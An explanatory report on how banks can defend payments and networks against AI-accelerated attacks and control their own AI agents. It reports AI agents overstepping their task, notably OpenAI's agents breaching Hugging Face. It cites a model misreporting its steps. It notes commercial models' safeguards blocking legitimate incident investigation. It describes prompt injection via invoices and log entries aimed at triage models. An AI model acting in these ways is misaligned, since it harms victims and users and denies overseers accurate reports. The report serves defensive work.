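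Banks often report progress as the percentage of patches installed. The Dubai Financial Services Authority, which supervises firms in the emirate's international financial centre, offers another measure, "time to verified exposure reduction", in its non-binding discussion paper *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026). The measure is meant to show whether a firm can reduce its exposure before an attacker uses it. A bank could measure the time from when a flaw becomes public to when a test confirms that attackers can no longer use it on any important system.

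Suppose a bank knows of 400 servers that run PHP, installs the patch on 392 of them within a day, and reports that 98% are patched. Only ten of the 400 face the internet, but two of those lack the patch, so a fifth of the servers that an outsider can reach are still vulnerable. If one of the two runs the website where firms enter payments, the bank has barely reduced its most serious risk. Some of the 392 may also still be running the old version because nobody has restarted the program. The percentage leaves out any servers missing from the inventory.

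InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that on the day of the release, operators had to work out whether they used PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell whether the update had taken effect. To verify a repair, staff can check the version of each running program, scan the bank's public addresses from outside and try the attack safely on a copy of the system.

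The measure also credits a bank for shielding a server or switching it off, which a count of patches ignores. In the example, closing the two open servers for an afternoon would do more good than patching the six internal ones. Staff have to test a shield as strictly as a patch, though, or the measure will stop counting the exposure too early.

The starting point for measuring repair time also matters. If a bank measures from the day it learns of a flaw, hearing about it three days late and repairing it in one day counts as one day, although customers were at risk for four. Even measuring from the public notice can miss the first attacks. Someone was already trying out the PHP flaws on 17 October. A patch does not remove an intruder who has already got in, so after an emergency of this kind staff have to search the affected servers for signs of earlier entry. cPanel published a script for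 this alongside its patch in April.

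## Limiting what an intruder or an AI agent can reach

Some patches will come too late, so a bank has to plan for an intruder taking control of one of its computers. For example, the intruder might control the computer of a clerk who enters payments for corporate customers. If that computer can connect to the core ledger and holds an administrator's password, the intruder may be able to alter balances that same afternoon. Restricting the computer to what the clerk's job requires puts several more barriers in the way, and each attempt to get past one may set off an alarm.

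### Barriers inside the network

Intruders used stolen credentials (passwords and other proofs of identity) to get in in 13% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 data, according to *When machines attack*. Unpatched flaws accounted for more than twice that share, but intruders also need credentials once they are inside. In AISI's simulated office network, The Last Ones, a model has to steal credentials from web browsers and password databases to reach the protected data.

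Many firms ask for a one-time code as well as a password, but a fake login page can pass both to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant sign-in uses a secret key stored in a phone or a small hardware device. The device responds only to the genuine web address, so a fake page gets nothing an attacker could use to sign in. The method doesn't help if the intruder already controls the employee's computer and waits for the employee to sign in.

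After an employee signs in, the computer stores a digital pass so that they don't have to sign in again for every request. A stolen pass works only until it expires, so one that lasts 15 minutes gives a thief much less time than one that lasts a month. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over AISI's hardened network, so it would have had to replace a 15-minute pass about 60 times. A model can do that easily unless each renewal requires something malware can't supply, such as the employee touching a hardware device.

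*Least privilege* means giving each person and program only the access the job needs. Suppose 200 administrators can change a bank's ledger, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing control of their account to an intruder. If these chances are independent, there is an 87% chance that an intruder gets at least one account in a year. If only six people can change the ledger, the chance falls to 6%. The bank can reduce it further by granting access only for an approved hour.

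*Segmentation* divides the network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. Without it, any of 5,000 office computers might be able to connect to the ledger. Segmentation can limit that access to two or three machines, which staff can watch closely. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a non-binding draft from June 2026, suggests dividing the network most finely around the most valuable systems.

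Administrators need extra protection because their passwords give access to so many systems. A bank can give each administrator a second computer, used only for managing systems, that has no email or web browser. Malware that arrives by email then infects the administrator's ordinary computer, where nobody types an administrator's password.

Older networks often accept a request because it comes from inside the building. Under *zero trust*, software checks who is making each request, from which machine and for what, even if the request comes from inside. It may refuse if a payments clerk suddenly asks for a list of all administrators. But if an intruder uses the clerk's own computer to do things the clerk normally does, the requests look genuine.

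Two models took over AISI's hardened network even though it had some of these barriers. The Financial Stability Board recommends several layers, so that if an intruder breaches one, the others still work. Some of these layers should sit outside the network, in the rules for releasing money.

### Controls on the payment itself

Banks design payment controls on the assumption that an intruder can already write a convincing payment order. The most common control is to require a second person to approve a large payment. A bank can also limit the amount that may leave in one payment, in one day or to one recipient. It can hold the first payment to a new recipient for a day or more, or confirm the order through a separate channel, for example by calling the customer on a number it recorded long before.

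The 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank is a good test of these controls because journalists and investigators have reconstructed it almost hour by hour. According to TBS Graduates' *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist*, the thieves used malware that recorded the typing of two bank officials to get their login details in January. On Thursday 4 February, the day before the weekend in Bangladesh, they sent 35 payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept dollars.

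The New York Fed first rejected all 35 payment orders because they didn't name the banks that would receive the money for the recipients. Fortune (2016) reported that the thieves corrected the format and resent the orders later that day. Five of them then went through.

| What happened to the orders | Orders | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New York held them for a sanctions check | 30 | $850 million |
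| New York paid, but the money came back from Sri Lanka | 1 | $20 million |
| New York paid, and the money disappeared in the Philippines | 4 | $81 million |
| Total | 35 | $951 million |

The two largest sums saved in the Bangladesh Bank heist were saved by luck. Das and Spicer, reporting for Reuters, found that the address of a bank in the Philippines contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. The match helped to stop most of the money. In the $20 million payment to a foundation in Sri Lanka, the thieves misspelled "foundation" as "fundation". Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment on, and a Sri Lankan bank asked Bangladesh Bank about it, and the payment was cancelled, according to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*.

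A thief with a language model would be unlikely to misspell "foundation" or leave out the receiving banks. The model could also check the recipients' details against public sanctions lists. If all 35 orders had gone through and the money had been lost, the loss would have been almost twelve times as large.

The barriers inside the network might have stopped the thieves earlier, but the public evidence about the central bank's network is incomplete, so the judgements in this table are tentative.

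| Barrier | Would it have stopped the loss in 2016? | Does a faster, cheaper attacker change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Perhaps, because recorded keystrokes would not have been enough to sign in | Yes, malware can wait for a real sign-in and act at once |
| Short-lived credentials | Perhaps, because the thieves had the logins for about two weeks before they used them | Yes, a model can use a stolen login within minutes |
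| Least privilege | Probably not, if the two officials needed to send payments | No |
| Segmentation and separate workstations | Probably, if they had kept the malware away from the SWIFT software | Partly, since a model can search for a forgotten connection at little cost |
| Zero trust | Perhaps, if the checks had treated 35 orders in a day as unusual | Partly, since an attacker can afford to imitate normal behaviour for weeks |

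Requiring a second approver would probably not have helped, because the thieves had two officials' logins and could have acted as both people. The second person has to approve the payment on a separate device that shows the amount and recipient and that an intruder in the bank's network cannot control.

A limit on payments would have reduced the loss, but only if it applied to their total. The thieves sent $81 million to the Philippines in four payments. With a limit of $10 million per payment, they could have split the same amount into nine orders. If the two central banks had instead agreed on a limit of $10 million a day for all new recipients combined, at most $20 million could have left on Thursday and Friday, the two days New York was open before the weekend.

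As attacks get cheaper, banks need lower limits. Suppose a limit caps each theft at $50,000 and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. A thief who pays Mythos Preview's estimated price spends at least $500,000 on each success and loses money. At $168 an attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on AISI's hardened network, each success costs $16,800, so the thief makes a profit before the cost of laundering the money. The thief could also repeat the attack at hundreds of small banks.

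Whether a delay would have worked depends on how the bank counted the delay. Malware had interfered with the records that normally confirm each SWIFT message, according to PYMNTS's *Anatomy Of A Bank Heist, SWIFT-ly Done By Phishers*, so Bangladesh Bank was slow to notice. Financial Advisor reports that the bank emailed and faxed New York on Saturday but could not reach anyone there by phone over the weekend. It sent stop orders through SWIFT on Monday 8 February, which was a bank holiday in the Philippines. The thieves still withdrew the money, which disappeared into casinos, according to ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist*.

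A 24-hour delay would have ended on Friday, a day before the first request to stop the payments. A delay of two New York working days would have lasted through Monday, so the stop orders would have arrived in time if the New York Fed had acted on them the same day. It replied on Tuesday, according to American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says*, so three working days would have been safer. Working faster doesn't help an attacker get past such a delay, but hiding the pending payments from the bank's staff until it ends may. Staff therefore need to check the list of pending payments on a system that the intruder can't alter.

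A telephone call from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to Bangladesh Bank would have been the surest protection against the theft. If nobody in Dhaka answered on a Thursday night, the New York Fed would have had to wait until someone did. An AI model can imitate an official's voice, so the bank that holds the money has to make the call itself, to a number that nobody can change through the payment system. After the theft, the two central banks agreed on a multi-level payment authentication system.

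The New York Fed could have asked for such a system earlier. In *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks*, Spicer and Finkle (2016) report that its security officials had worried about thieves taking over a foreign central bank's computers, but had judged it unlikely. Fortune (2016) reported that Richard Dzina, a New York Fed executive, told a conference that staff had "acted properly" because the thieves had valid credentials. A valid credential doesn't prove who is using it, so his argument is a fair defence of the staff but not of the procedure.

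### Controlling the bank's own AI agents

A bank that runs AI agents gives them the kind of access that thieves try to steal. If an agent reads suppliers' invoices, matches them with orders and prepares payments, an attacker could hide instructions in an invoice to make the agent send the money elsewhere. This is called *prompt injection*, and it can work because a language model doesn't reliably separate the document it is reading from the instructions it should follow. The Asian Banker also describes "memory poisoning", in which an attacker influences an agent's behaviour over time by planting false information in the material it looks up.

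The agent can also cause harm without an attacker. If its task is to clear the backlog of unpaid invoices, it might pay those that have no matching order. OpenAI's agents also had a legitimate task when they broke into Hugging Face in July. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board suggested that firms adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees", but it dropped the idea from the final guidance in October. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the Board now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

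The authorities advise banks to start with an inventory of the agents they run. Each agent should have its own identity and a person responsible for it. If three agents share an employee's login, staff can't tell afterwards which agent made a payment, or whether the employee did. Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, makes this point in *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It suggests giving an agent short-lived access when it needs it, and a fixed list of tools it may use.

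The invoice agent would therefore have permission to read invoices and orders and to write draft payments, but no access to customers' accounts or direct connection to the payment system. A successful prompt injection could produce a false draft but could not send money.

An AI agent with narrow permissions can still cause harm by combining actions it is allowed to take. If it can both update suppliers' bank details and prepare payments, a false invoice could lead it to replace a supplier's account number with a thief's and then prepare a payment to that account. The DFSA, Dubai's financial supervisor, therefore asks whether firms control the outcomes they intend as well as the actions they permit. A bank could let one agent change account numbers and another prepare payments, and have an employee confirm every change with the supplier.

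An activity log should record which data and tools an AI agent used at each step. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests checking for agents that search more databases than their tasks require. It also mentions research in which a model's account of its steps differed from what it actually did. The systems the agent uses should therefore write the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

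### How many approvals a person can read

The June draft suggests requiring one or two people to approve an agent's payments above a certain value, and the final guidance tells firms to set clear triggers for human approval based on risk. Firms need rules like these because people can't check every payment. If the invoice agent prepares 2,000 payments a day and a careful check takes three minutes, checking them all would take 100 hours a day, the work of about 13 people.

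Suppose only 2% of the payments, or 40 a day, exceed €50,000. If the bank checks only these, the work takes two hours, but an attacker could submit 20 false invoices for €49,000 each and take €980,000 without anyone checking them. The bank could also require approval whenever a supplier's account is new or has recently changed. If that adds 60 payments a day, the checks take five hours in total, which one employee can manage.

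That employee may still stop reading after the first few hundred correct payments. The Financial Stability Board recommends investigating reviewers who always approve what an agent proposes. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because the agent may nearly always be right. A bank can get better evidence by adding, say, 20 false payments a month to the queue and blocking them from leaving the bank. If the reviewer approves eight, the reviewer misses about 40% of such errors.

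### Stopping an agent

An order to stop is unreliable if it depends on the agent obeying it. It is safer to use a system the agent can't reach to cancel its credentials and cut its connections. Staff also have to stop any other agents it has started. If the agent is stopped after sending 1,200 of the day's 2,000 draft payments for approval, someone has to work out which ones it sent, or the bank may pay some suppliers twice and others not at all. OSFI suggests keeping a manual way of doing the work and testing it, which requires employees who still know how to do it.

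Many banks seem unprepared to handle a failing AI system. CIMCON, which sells risk-management software, cites a June survey by Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of 230 banking professionals said they were least prepared to either stop an AI system or report its failures to regulators. CIMCON concludes that nearly three in four banks aren't confident they could shut down a faulty system, but the survey doesn't show that, because the figure combines two different problems and the question was only about where banks are weakest.

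JPMorganChase told the Financial Stability Board that it was working on controls of this kind, including automatic cut-offs and ways for people to override an agent. It described them as preparation for more advanced agents. A bank has good reason to build the controls before it uses such agents, because it is hard to take permissions away from an agent once other work depends on it.

### What the barriers cost and how they fail

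A customer paying €40,000 for a flat has probably never paid the seller before. If her bank holds payments to new recipients for two working days, she may not get the keys on the agreed date. The bank could let her register the seller a week earlier, so the delay ends before the payment is due. A thief with her login could also register a recipient, so the bank should tell her about any new recipient through another channel. Companies that pay hundreds of new suppliers will want higher limits and shorter delays, and a bank that refuses may lose them to a competitor.

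Temporary exceptions to access limits tend to outlast the need for them. During an outage, a supplier's engineer may need wide access to the ledger, and everyone may then forget to remove it. If a bank grants ten such exceptions a month and forgets to remove 5% of them, 30 will remain after five years. Access should therefore end automatically unless someone renews it. OSFI recommends regular reviews of what agents may access, but a manager who receives a list of 300 permissions may approve them all without checking each one.

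Some old systems can't be separated properly. Dozens of programs may use the same login to reach a decades-old ledger, and the bank can't give each program its own permissions without rewriting code that few people understand. The bank can instead put a gateway in front of the ledger that identifies each program and blocks requests it shouldn't make. This is cheaper than replacing the ledger, but the gateway becomes a valuable target, and payments stop if it fails.

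Zero trust creates a similar dependence on the service that checks identities. The DFSA warns that firms with different suppliers may unknowingly rely on the same one. If that service fails, employees can't sign in, including those who would repair it. A bank therefore needs a few emergency accounts that work without it. An intruder would want these accounts most, so the bank should keep their credentials offline, sound an alarm whenever anyone uses them, and replace them after each use.

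## Detecting and containing an attack within minutes

Barriers inside a network slow intruders down, but that helps only if someone notices the intruders in the meantime. When two AI models took over AISI's hardened network, nobody was watching it. A large bank has a security team on duty day and night, and that team has to work out what is happening before the intruders reach anything important.

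### From an event to a decision

Almost everything a computer does leaves a record, including sign-ins, commands, connections to other machines and payment orders. Security teams call each record an event. A central program collects events, compares them with fixed rules and each user's habits, and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. An analyst then looks up related events and either closes the alarm or declares an incident. For an incident, a senior colleague decides what to cut off, usually after asking the manager of any service that would stop.

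Suppose a payments clerk's account signs in from her own computer at 02:10 on a Saturday. At 02:12 the computer runs a command that lists the bank's administrators. By 02:15 it has tried to connect to forty other machines, and at 02:20 someone uses her account to add a new recipient for corporate payments. Together these events are strong evidence of a break-in, although each could be innocent on its own. The clerk might be working late, for example, or a support program might be checking the network.

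Antivirus software might find nothing here, because the intruder has used only the bank's own tools. Adrian and colleagues note that the vast majority of detected attacks involve no malicious software and use authorised access. The team therefore has to look for unusual behaviour as well as harmful programs.

### The 29-minute average

*Breakout time* is the time between an intruder's first entry and first move to another machine in the network. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. The company reports a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. Adrian and colleagues describe the same change as a 65% reduction in time, but that would put the 2024 average at 83 minutes.

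CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes covers break-ins it observed by criminals seeking money, and is not specific to banks. It leaves out government spies, who may move slowly to stay hidden, and intruders whom defenders stopped on the first machine, who have no breakout time. A few slow break-ins can pull up an average, so the typical criminal may need less than 29 minutes.

Some more recent attacks have been faster. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), which covers CrowdStrike's August report, describes attackers who went from taking over an account to copying data out in less than five minutes. One case is weak evidence of the average speed, but it shows that an intruder can do harm quickly if the first account already has access to valuable data.

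A bank with good internal barriers should have more than 29 minutes before it loses control of its payments, since even GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed hours on AISI's hardened network. But each machine the intruder reaches adds work, because staff have to examine it and replace any passwords stored on it.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a bank records ten million events a day and its software wrongly flags 0.01% of them, producing 1,000 false alarms. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all takes about 167 hours a day, which would require 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day. A bank with ten analysts on duty each day could check only 480 alarms, leaving more than half unread.

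The bank could tighten its rules to flag less, but they would then miss more real attacks. It could also have an AI model read each alarm first, together with the related events. Suppose the model closes 95% of the false alarms but also 5% of the real ones.

| Illustrative day | Analysts read every alarm | A model sorts the alarms first |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms that reach analysts | 1,000 | 50 |
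| Hours of work | 167 | 8 |
| Real alarms that the model wrongly closes | None | 1 in 20 |

The model saves about 158 hours a day, but an intruder who sets off one alarm has a one-in-twenty chance of escaping notice. For an intruder who sets off four alarms, the chance would be one in 160,000 if the model's errors were independent. They probably aren't, because if the model misclassifies the intruder's activity as an administrator's maintenance, it may close all four alarms for the same reason.

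Spot checks reveal little about how often the model dismisses real attacks. If one of the roughly 950 closed alarms is real and analysts recheck 50 at random, they have about a 5% chance of finding it. The bank learns more by having testers imitate attacks and counting how many the model dismisses.

The intruder can also write some of what the model reads. A file name or web request may contain an instruction to treat the activity as harmless, which is another form of prompt injection. The model should therefore not be able to delete events or switch off a rule, and some alarms, such as those about ledger administrators' accounts, should always go to a person.

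### What AI did for the defenders at Hugging Face

The most detailed public example of AI-assisted defence comes from July's break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company was already using a language model to sort its alarms, and connections between several signals exposed the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions, reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from activity meant to distract. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

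The time saved is the company's own estimate, and no second team worked without AI for comparison. Detection went less well than the investigation. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), by the IT company noze, summarises a fuller report that Hugging Face published on 27 July. Several monitoring tools had picked up signs of the attack while it was running, but the alarms did not get a high enough priority and nobody connected them in time.

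According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on Saturday 11 July, and staff cut their access on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. The case is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up an investigation, but weaker evidence that it stops an attack sooner.

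The investigators first sent the logs to commercial frontier models, but the logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A bank could face the same obstacle, so it should choose and test such a model before an incident, since it won't have time during one.

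Banks seem to be at an early stage of using AI for defence. Australia's financial regulators held nine roundtables in June and July with more than 380 organisations, mostly financial firms and their suppliers. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) records growing interest in defensive AI, but participants acknowledged that few firms could yet use it at scale in a controlled and measurable way. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026) adds that results depend on both the model and its "harness", the tools, workflows and controls around it. To judge the clerk's sign-in at 02:10, for example, a model must be able to look up her working hours and any maintenance planned for that night.

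### Automatic isolation or human approval

Once the team suspects a break-in, it can isolate the affected computer by cutting its connections to the rest of the network. A bank can let software do this immediately or require a person to approve it first. The table compares the two options for a hypothetical intruder who gets in at 02:00.

| Step | Human approval | Automatic isolation |
|---|---|---|
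| The central program raises an alarm | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| The alarm waits for an analyst | 15 minutes | 0 |
| An analyst or a model examines it | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Someone wakes the manager and gets approval | 20 minutes | 0 |
| The computer loses its connections | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Total | 55 minutes | 7 minutes |

The human route takes almost twice the average breakout time. The automatic route takes much less than the average, but it would still be far too slow for the 27-second case.

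Responding quickly to a false alarm disrupts legitimate work. Suppose that isolating a clerk's computer by mistake costs €200 in lost work, while leaving a real intruder on it for another 48 minutes costs €500,000 on average. Automatic isolation is then worthwhile if at least one alarm in about 2,500 is real. For the bank's connection to T2, suppose a mistaken stop costs €3 million and the same delay in stopping a real attack costs €12 million. Automatic isolation is then worthwhile only if the alarm has at least a 20% chance of being real, and few alarms are that reliable. The €3 million also excludes the harm to other banks, which stop receiving money they were counting on.

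An intruder who learns the rule could also fake signs of an attack near the payment systems, making the bank stop its own payments without the intruder gaining control of them. Requiring human approval before payments stop offers some protection, but it gives an intruder more time during a real attack.

Official advice encourages automated defence but also calls for human approval of some actions. In a joint statement in May, the Financial Conduct Authority, Bank of England and Treasury (2026) told British firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that work about as fast as AI-driven attacks. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) finds it unclear whether this applies to every firm or only to those that use frontier AI, and advises firms to record why they did or did not adopt such defences. But *When machines attack* lists human approval for high-impact actions among the safeguards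 needed when firms give AI more autonomy. Disconnecting a bank from T2 is a high-impact action, so the bank needs different rules for different systems.

### Actions agreed in advance

A bank can decide in advance which actions software may take on its own on each system and which require a person. The following division would suit the hypothetical bank.

| System | Software may act at once | A named person must approve |
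|---|---|---|
| Office computer | Cut all connections except one to the security team | Erasing and rebuilding it |
| Administrator's account | End its sessions and block new ones | Blocking all administrators |
| Payments website | Hold payments to new recipients | Closing the website |
| Connection to SWIFT and T2 | Hold payments that break a limit | Disconnecting the bank |
| Core ledger | Refuse access from unusual machines | Shutting it down |

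Everything in the middle column is easy to undo. If the alarm was false, staff can reconnect a computer or release a payment within minutes. But the bank can't call back a payment once T2 has settled it. Holding suspicious payments for half an hour is therefore a better first response than disconnecting the bank or letting the payments through. Staff should also save a copy of the computer's memory before restarting it, because a restart may erase traces of the intruder.

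Some of this automation is already on sale. In July the security company Blackpoint Cyber released an AI agent that, by the company's own description, contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts by itself when confidence in the alarm is high (SecurityInfoWatch, *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response*, 2026). A bank that buys such a tool should first run it for a few weeks without letting it act, and count how often it would have cut off an innocent employee.

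The actions in the right-hand column depend on someone answering the phone. APRA and ASIC report that participants thought weak arrangements for escalating decisions could be as disruptive as weak technical controls. In their summary, the regulators treat it as a priority gap if managers would debate a shutdown for the first time during an attack. Someone on duty at 03:00 on a Sunday must have written authority to disconnect the bank without finding a board member first. If each person is on call one week in six, the bank needs six people who understand payments well enough to decide, plus deputies.

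The bank also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. For an office computer, the isolation can stay in place until morning. For the connection to T2, the bank might let ordinary payments continue for ten minutes while the system calls a deputy, then hold all payments above a set amount. Staff should rehearse this at night, with the usual manager unavailable.

Fast isolation can go wrong even when the alarm is real. An intruder who has been in the network for weeks may control several machines, and cutting off one alerts the intruder. Some investigators therefore prefer to watch quietly until they know every machine involved, then cut them all off together. That is reasonable against a slow spy but dangerous against an AI agent that can take over more machines while the team watches. Isolation is also only the first step in removing an intruder. At Hugging Face, staff also had to replace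 credentials and rebuild the affected machines.

### Decoy accounts and files

Decoys reduce false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them. A bank can create an administrator account that no one uses, or a file called "payment passwords" that contains nothing of value, and raise an alarm whenever someone tries to use the account or open the file. Amazon's decoy servers gave early warning of the PHP attacks.

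If 50 of a bank's 1,000 accounts are decoys and an intruder tries 20 accounts at random, the intruder has about a 64% chance of touching at least one decoy. Real intruders don't choose at random, so the decoys should look like the accounts they want most. The decoys must also have no real access, or the bank will have added another way in.

Backup programs and the bank's own scanners may open decoy files, so staff have to exclude them from the alarm. A capable model may identify a decoy account by its lack of history and avoid it, but checking every account's history before using it would leave more traces for the security team to find.

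### What AI developers can see

When an attacker uses a commercial model, the developer can examine both the requests and the model's answers, which the bank may never see. The developer can refuse a request, suspend the account and warn the victim. Anthropic's study of banned accounts shows that suspensions are common.

An AI developer may be slow to ban an attacker. Claude's refusals did not stop the attacker in Mexico, whose campaign lasted for weeks. The catalogue of attack methods that Anthropic used to sort misuse lists individual techniques, but according to *When machines attack*, it does not yet cover the use of an agent to run a whole attack, which is one of the things that distinguish the most dangerous users. A developer that checks each request separately may see only a series of ordinary programming tasks.

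OpenAI was slow to recognise an attack by its own agents. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the agents' first recorded action was on 9 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day but didn't realise until 20 July that its own test had caused the breach. This is only indirect evidence of how fast a developer would spot a criminal using its model, because monitoring of an internal test may differ from monitoring of paying customers. Still, a bank that needs to contain an intruder within minutes can't rely on a warning from the developer.

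Defenders get no such warning with open-weight models. When Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, the model's developer could not see the logs or stop the work, and the same is true when a criminal runs the model this way. A developer can close the account of someone it catches illegally reselling access to its model, but it can't cut off an attacker who runs the model on their own machine.

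## Keeping payments running and restoring clean systems

Cutting off an intruder usually stops some of the bank's own services too, and the bank then has to restore them. Banks have long prepared for losing a data centre to a fire or a power cut. A second centre holds an up-to-date copy of the records and takes over if the first one fails. After a power cut, the first centre's records are still correct when the power returns.

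An attack can defeat this arrangement. A second centre that copies every change within seconds also copies false balances and malicious software. The intruder may still be in the network during repairs, and other firms may refuse to reconnect until they are sure the bank won't infect them. CPMI-IOSCO's *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (2016), by the international committees of payment overseers and securities regulators, warns that attackers are often hard to remove completely and the extent of the damage is hard to determine. It adds that a small participant can be as dangerous to a payment system as a large one, so even a small bank should expect to be cut off.

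Constant copying gives little protection against malware, as the Danish shipping company Maersk found in June 2017. It had about 150 copies of the directory that controls who may use which computer, and each copy updated the others. The NotPetya malware wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack.

### Running a minimum service

Suppose an attack stops a bank's payment software at 10:00, with 24,000 of the day's 30,000 payments still to send. Of these, 300 are urgent, such as wages due today and money that other payment systems need before they can settle. The bank has spare terminals that connect directly to the settlement system. If two employees need six minutes to enter and approve a payment there, 15 pairs can send 150 an hour. They would finish the urgent payments in two hours, but all 24,000 would take 160 hours.

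The bank therefore has to agree in advance which payments go first. It also needs a current list of those payments that it can read when its main systems are down.

CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), which gives voluntary advice to financial market infrastructures, suggests similar measures for a whole payment system. The operator can process critical payments partly by hand, accept instructions through a backup channel or stay open later. It needs to agree and rehearse these measures with its members beforehand. But a thief who can't get a false order past the normal checks might stop the payment software in order to send the order by emergency email. Call-backs and payment limits therefore have to apply in an emergency too.

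A second payment system built with different technology would carry far more than 150 payments an hour, and one software flaw would be less likely to stop both it and the main system. A device that passes data in only one direction can send records to the second system without giving an intruder a way to control it. But staff have to maintain and test both systems, and CPMI-IOSCO's toolkit warns that the added complexity can undermine the resilience the second system was meant to provide. The expense is easier to justify for a settlement system, which nobody can replace at short notice, than for a medium-sized bank.

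### Backups and clean software

While the minimum service runs, other staff look for the *golden point*, the last moment when the records and systems were free of the intruder's changes. They need copies that the intruder could not reach or alter. Some storage systems lock each record until a set date, so even an administrator can't delete it sooner. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking supervisor, recommends a further protected copy, separate from the usual backups. In June 2026 it told banks without one to reconsider (*Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats*).

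Locked storage preserves whatever the bank puts into it, including false balances. If the bank keeps copies for only 30 days, an intruder who entered 45 days ago may have infected the software in every copy.

The bank can get round this by restoring software and data separately. It reinstalls the software from the makers' originals and its own checked code, then loads recent data and verifies it. Rebuilding is faster if the bank stores its server and network set-up as instructions a computer can run, because staff then don't have to configure hundreds of machines from memory. The bank has to protect those instructions as carefully as the backups.

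Banks and payment operators should rebuild their systems in an isolated recovery environment, a set of machines with no connection to the internet or the damaged network. One team can restore systems there while another investigates the attack.

Freshly installed software can still contain the flaw that let the intruder in. If that flaw is a zero-day, an intruder with an AI agent could get back in within hours of the restart, so the bank has to shield the restored system until the vendor releases a patch.

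### Reconciling balances and unfinished payments

Suppose the last clean copy of the bank's ledger dates from 06:00, four hours before the attack. If staff simply restored it, the accounts of customers who paid bills that morning would show money that had already left the bank. Staff also have to *reconcile* the records, which means comparing the bank's own with the settlement system's. In this example, the two sets contain 6,000 outgoing payments between them.

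| Bank's own record | Settlement system's record | Payments | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | Settled | 5,940 | Enter them in the restored ledger |
| Sent | Missing | 40 | Find out where each one stopped before sending it again |
| Missing | Settled | 20 | Ask the customer whether the order was genuine |

The 20 payments in the last row are the most worrying, because the money has left and the intruder may have deleted the bank's record of it. The bank could pay the 40 unfinished ones twice if staff resend them too soon. If each of the 60 takes 15 minutes to resolve, eight people need just under two hours. If a tenth of the 6,000 payments didn't match, the same eight people would need almost 19 hours.

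Matching two sets of payment records finds only the entries where they disagree. If an intruder replaced a supplier's account number three weeks ago, both records show the same payment to the same wrong account. Staff therefore also have to compare account details with older copies and confirm recent changes with customers.

When the damage is small and well understood, the bank can correct the live records instead of going back to the golden point. CPMI-IOSCO's toolkit calls the first approach "fix-forward" and the second "fix-backward". Fixing forward saves hours, but the bank then runs payments on systems it doesn't fully trust.

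### Proving the system clean and reconnecting

The Dubai Financial Services Authority's paper describes the goal as "trusted recovery", meaning that a firm has restored its service and can again rely on its identities, systems, data and transaction records. A bank can show what it rebuilt, which passwords and keys it replaced, how the balances matched and how the intruder got in, though it can't prove that no intruder remains.

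Other firms will want to see this evidence. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* describes reconnection as gradually restoring technical access to an organisation that has been quarantined. In CPMI-IOSCO's toolkit, the bank first explains the cause and extent of the attack, then repairs its systems and provides assurance that they are safe. The settlement system reconnects the bank only after that, and tests the link before normal business resumes. An independent specialist may have to confirm the repairs.

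If 40 partners each demand their own investigation, the bank could be unable to make payments even with working systems. It should agree beforehand on what evidence its partners will accept, and have a specialist write one report for all of them. Neither the agreement nor the report is binding, so a partner can still refuse the evidence.

### Impact tolerances and the two-hour aim

An *impact tolerance* is the longest disruption of a critical operation that a firm decides it can allow. The bank in the example might decide that urgent payments must go out the same day and all others by noon the next day. It sets the limit by asking when a delay would seriously harm customers or other banks, and the limit shouldn't depend on how fast its technicians can work. If they can't restore payments within that limit, the bank has to improve its systems or prepare another way to pay.

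A bank can easily misjudge whether it meets the limit if it counts only the time needed to restore a service. Suppose the limit is eight hours, technicians need five hours to restore the service, and checking the data takes another four. The bank would expect to finish with three hours to spare, but it would miss the limit by an hour.

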